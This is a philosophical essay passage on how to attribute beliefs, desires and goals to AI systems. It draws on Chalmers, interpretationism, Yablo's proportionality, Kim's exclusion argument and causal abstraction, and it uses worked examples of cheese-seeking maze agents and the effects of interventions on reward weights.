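Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes several ways to work out what a system believes and wants. Davidson and Dennett start from behavior, and Lewis starts from all the physical facts. For AI systems, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, such as the algorithm, its current state and its history, together with relevant facts about the system's surroundings. He imagines a running log of a system's attitudes. During a chess game, the log might list the goal of winning and an 80% credence that a certain move will win.

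Chalmers takes two principles from philosophical theories of what mental states are about. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behavior it leads to. Both principles support interpreting the cheese channels in the maze network as a representation of where the cheese is, but not of wanting it. Chalmers stresses that believing a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

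Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. A researcher can train a probe for the cheese's location because they know where the cheese is, but they have no known answers to train on for what the agent wants. Chalmers therefore says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. Behavior still matters in his account, since a system that wants something will tend to do what it believes will bring it about. He also doesn't think the system needs an architecture with beliefs and desires as basic parts.

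In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, Chalmers argues that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", which behavior alone is enough to establish. According to a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines a quasi-belief exactly as people like Dennett define a belief, but only as a stipulation. A chatbot that acts as though it wants to help has a quasi-desire to help, and whether it has a real desire is a further question. Block's machine would have quasi-desires too. "It has a quasi-desire for cheese" is therefore very close to the behavior claim.

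Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires without the qualifier "quasi". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They consider cases where a model invents a name for something new and uses the name to refer to it. A photocopier can't do this, and the behavior is easier to understand if the model has intentions. Interpretationists can accept that the model has intentions without supposing that it is conscious.

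Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). On this approach, the system has whichever set of desires best explains everything it does. Different sets can be compared because we would expect different replies from a system that wanted to be helpful, one that wanted to please and one that wanted to continue the text plausibly.

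The best case for this view is that people attribute desires to each other in the same way, without looking inside anyone's head. It is also stricter than it sounds. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake, and an interpretationist has to count this against the claim that the models wanted those outcomes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and find a good case for the representations but inconclusive evidence about action.

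Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for labeling an internal state as a belief or a desire are too fragile to be the foundation. Their argument has some support, since Gilg and colleagues couldn't steer Qwen's choices as they had steered Gemma's. But if two mechanisms produce the same behavior, examining that behavior won't show which one an agent has.

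### Red, scarlet and boiling water

Whether a pattern can be a cause depends partly on how detailed a cause has to be. Stephen Yablo, in "Mental Causation" (1992), imagines a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color is enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Redness is the better candidate for the cause because it leaves out the exact shade, which makes no difference to whether she pecks. Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect.

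In the same way, the exact activations of a network may be too specific to be the cause of what it does. If thousands of slightly different activation patterns would all have sent a robot left, and their common feature is a greater weight on speed than on safety, then that feature is the proportional cause. "It weights speed above safety" could therefore be a better explanation than a complete list of activations, as well as a shorter one.

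Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion by another route in 1990. In their example, a closed flask cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but had it missed, another would have done the same. The water's temperature ensured that some molecule would do this, though the temperature itself struck nothing. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that some sequence of electrical events will produce a result. Citing the temperature gives information that a description of the one molecule leaves out.

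A preference for speed might program for a left turn in this sense, by ensuring that some activations or other will produce it. Chalmers, who calls himself an explanatory pluralist, similarly argues that an algorithmic explanation may miss generalizations and fail to show why the system acted, even though it will often predict better than one that cites beliefs and desires.

### The exclusion objection

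Jaegwon Kim objected that higher-level causes of this kind have nothing left to do. His argument, applied to the robot, runs as follows:

1. The state of the robot's circuits is sufficient to cause its left turn.
2. The robot's preference for speed depends on the circuits but is something distinct from their state.
3. An effect doesn't normally have two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
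4. So the preference doesn't cause the turn.

The simplest reply is to deny step 2. In the corridor planner, the weight on cheese is itself a number in a particular place in memory, so it isn't a separate cause from the circuits. Kim was sympathetic to this reply. Its drawback is that "weights speed above safety" may refer to something different in every robot, which would leave us with many explanations instead of one general one.

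Yablo would reject step 3 for cases like this. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so a triangle's being red and its being scarlet aren't separate causes in the way two bullets are. Jackson and Pettit concede more, accepting that only the lower-level events produce the effect, but they deny that a good causal explanation has to cite those events.

Others replied that Kim's argument would also rule out causes in chemistry and biology. Kim answered that a large object can have powers its parts lack, such as its total weight, and that his problem arises only when two properties of the same object are both candidates for the cause and one depends on the other. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies reversed Kim's argument. They argued that if a cause must make a difference to its effect, and the robot would still have turned left had its circuits been in a slightly different state, then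 the exact circuit state is not the cause.

This last reply relies on Woodward's criterion, which requires that an intervention on the preference not affect the turn by any other route. But nobody can change the preference without changing some circuit. Woodward answers that we need to hold fixed only what could vary independently of the preference. So to show that a reward weight is a cause, one must be able to change the weight and whatever it consists of while changing little else.

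### Changing the weight and little else

The corridor agent stores a move for each of the 42 arrangements and always steps toward the cheese. With the agent in cell 4 and the cheese in cell 7, it steps right. If we keep that entry and reverse the other 41, the agent no longer seeks cheese in general, but it still steps right in this arrangement, so being a cheese-seeker made no difference to the step. The cheese's position did make a difference, because with the original table the agent would have stepped left if the cheese had been in cell 1. The faithful explanation of the step is therefore that the cheese was on the right, not that the agent values cheese.

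Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign example is like the first explanation. Changing what the sign means to people shows that they respond to its meaning, just as moving the cheese shows that the agent responds to the cheese, but neither test changes what the people or the agent wants.

Yablo's account and Jackson and Pettit's also give different results for the table. Being a cheese-seeker guarantees that the entry for this arrangement is "right", so the pattern seems to program for the step. But the step didn't require the pattern, so the pattern isn't proportional to it. A defender of the pattern could insist that any intervention must reverse all 42 entries at once. The step would then change, but only because its own entry had been changed. The planner, by contrast, stores a weight separately from any particular move, and reversing that one number reverses its choices in every arrangement.

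A large network has no table to read and no labeled number. Retraining it with a different reward changes too much at once to isolate a cause. Steering an identified representation, as Gilg and colleagues did in Gemma, comes closer to isolating one, though it can also have side effects.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests how to tell a change of goal from a change of behavior. One goal for a rat might be to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and another might be to reach the same yellow cheese and a small pink one. Combining the goals gives the rat three cheeses to reach, and the best route to all three generally isn't a mixture of the two old routes. If an edit meant to combine two goals makes an agent take an efficient new route, the edit has probably affected something that works as a goal. If the agent only joins pieces of its old routes, the edit may have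 affected only its habits.

Because reward weights are quantities, they allow an even stricter test. The mouse-like agent chose A over B when A was ahead by 0.4 on cheese and behind by 0.3 on danger. If someone multiplies the agent's weight on cheese by k, A's lead becomes 0.4k − 0.3, so the choice should flip when k falls below 0.75. If the chosen option in another pair is ahead by 0.5 on cheese and behind by 0.2 on danger, that choice should flip when k falls below 0.4. An edit that actually lowers the weight should flip the first choice before the second as it is strengthened, and the strengths at which the two choices flip should predict when others will. An edit that only makes the agent avoid one option need not follow this pattern.

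### Causal abstraction

Researchers have a formal version of this requirement, called causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. Let L be the network and H a simpler model of it, such as "multiply the cheese lead by the weight, subtract the danger and choose". A map τ translates states of the network into states of the model, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input and every permitted intervention i,

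τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the model.

Suppose a network stores its weight on cheese in two units, with activations of 0.6 and 0.4, and the map τ adds them to get a weight of 1. With the first pair of options above, the network computes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so it chooses A. Lowering the weight to 0.5 in the model gives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the model chooses B. Setting the network's units to 0.5 and 0, or to 0.2 and 0.3, also lowers the weight to 0.5, and in both cases the network computes −0.1 and chooses B. The choice depends only on the total, so the total is the proportional cause, as red was for Sophie.

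Now suppose the second unit counts double when the network compares options. Setting the units to 0.5 and 0 still gives −0.1, but setting them to 0 and 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the network chooses A. "A weight of 0.5" no longer has a single effect, so we can't cite the sum of the units as a cause. Medicine has had the same problem with total cholesterol, whose effect on the heart depends on which kind has risen.

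Real networks rarely match a model exactly, so researchers usually report how often the two agree across many interventions, most of them activation patches. The result also depends on which maps between the network and the model they allow. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm if maps can be arbitrarily complicated. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. In both cases, the fit means little unless the researcher restricted the options beforehand, for example to linear maps, and then tested the map on new interventions.

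### Which disagreements are about facts

Dennett, Block and Kim could agree on every entry in the corridor agent's table, and on what changing any entry would do, and still disagree about whether the agent wants cheese and whether that want caused its step. Much of this disagreement would be about what "want" and "cause" should cover. Someone who counts anything that guarantees an effect as causally relevant can say that the agent went right because it seeks cheese, while someone who follows Woodward should say only that it went right because the cheese was there. Chalmers similarly expects disputes over which states are really beliefs to be at least partly verbal.

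Other questions don't depend on word choice. One is whether an agent has a state that someone can change separately from its individual actions. Another is whether changing that state shifts the agent's choices as the supposed weights imply. The planner has such a state, but the table lacks one even if we call its pattern a cause.

The dispute over Ella is harder to classify. If two interpretations predict her behavior equally well forever, no experiment on that behavior can show which is right, but someone who thinks that one of them is true still disagrees with Dennett. Who is right matters less for a trained network. Researchers can in principle inspect and change every part of it, so if two sets of weights differ on anything that affects its behavior, some intervention should reveal the difference.
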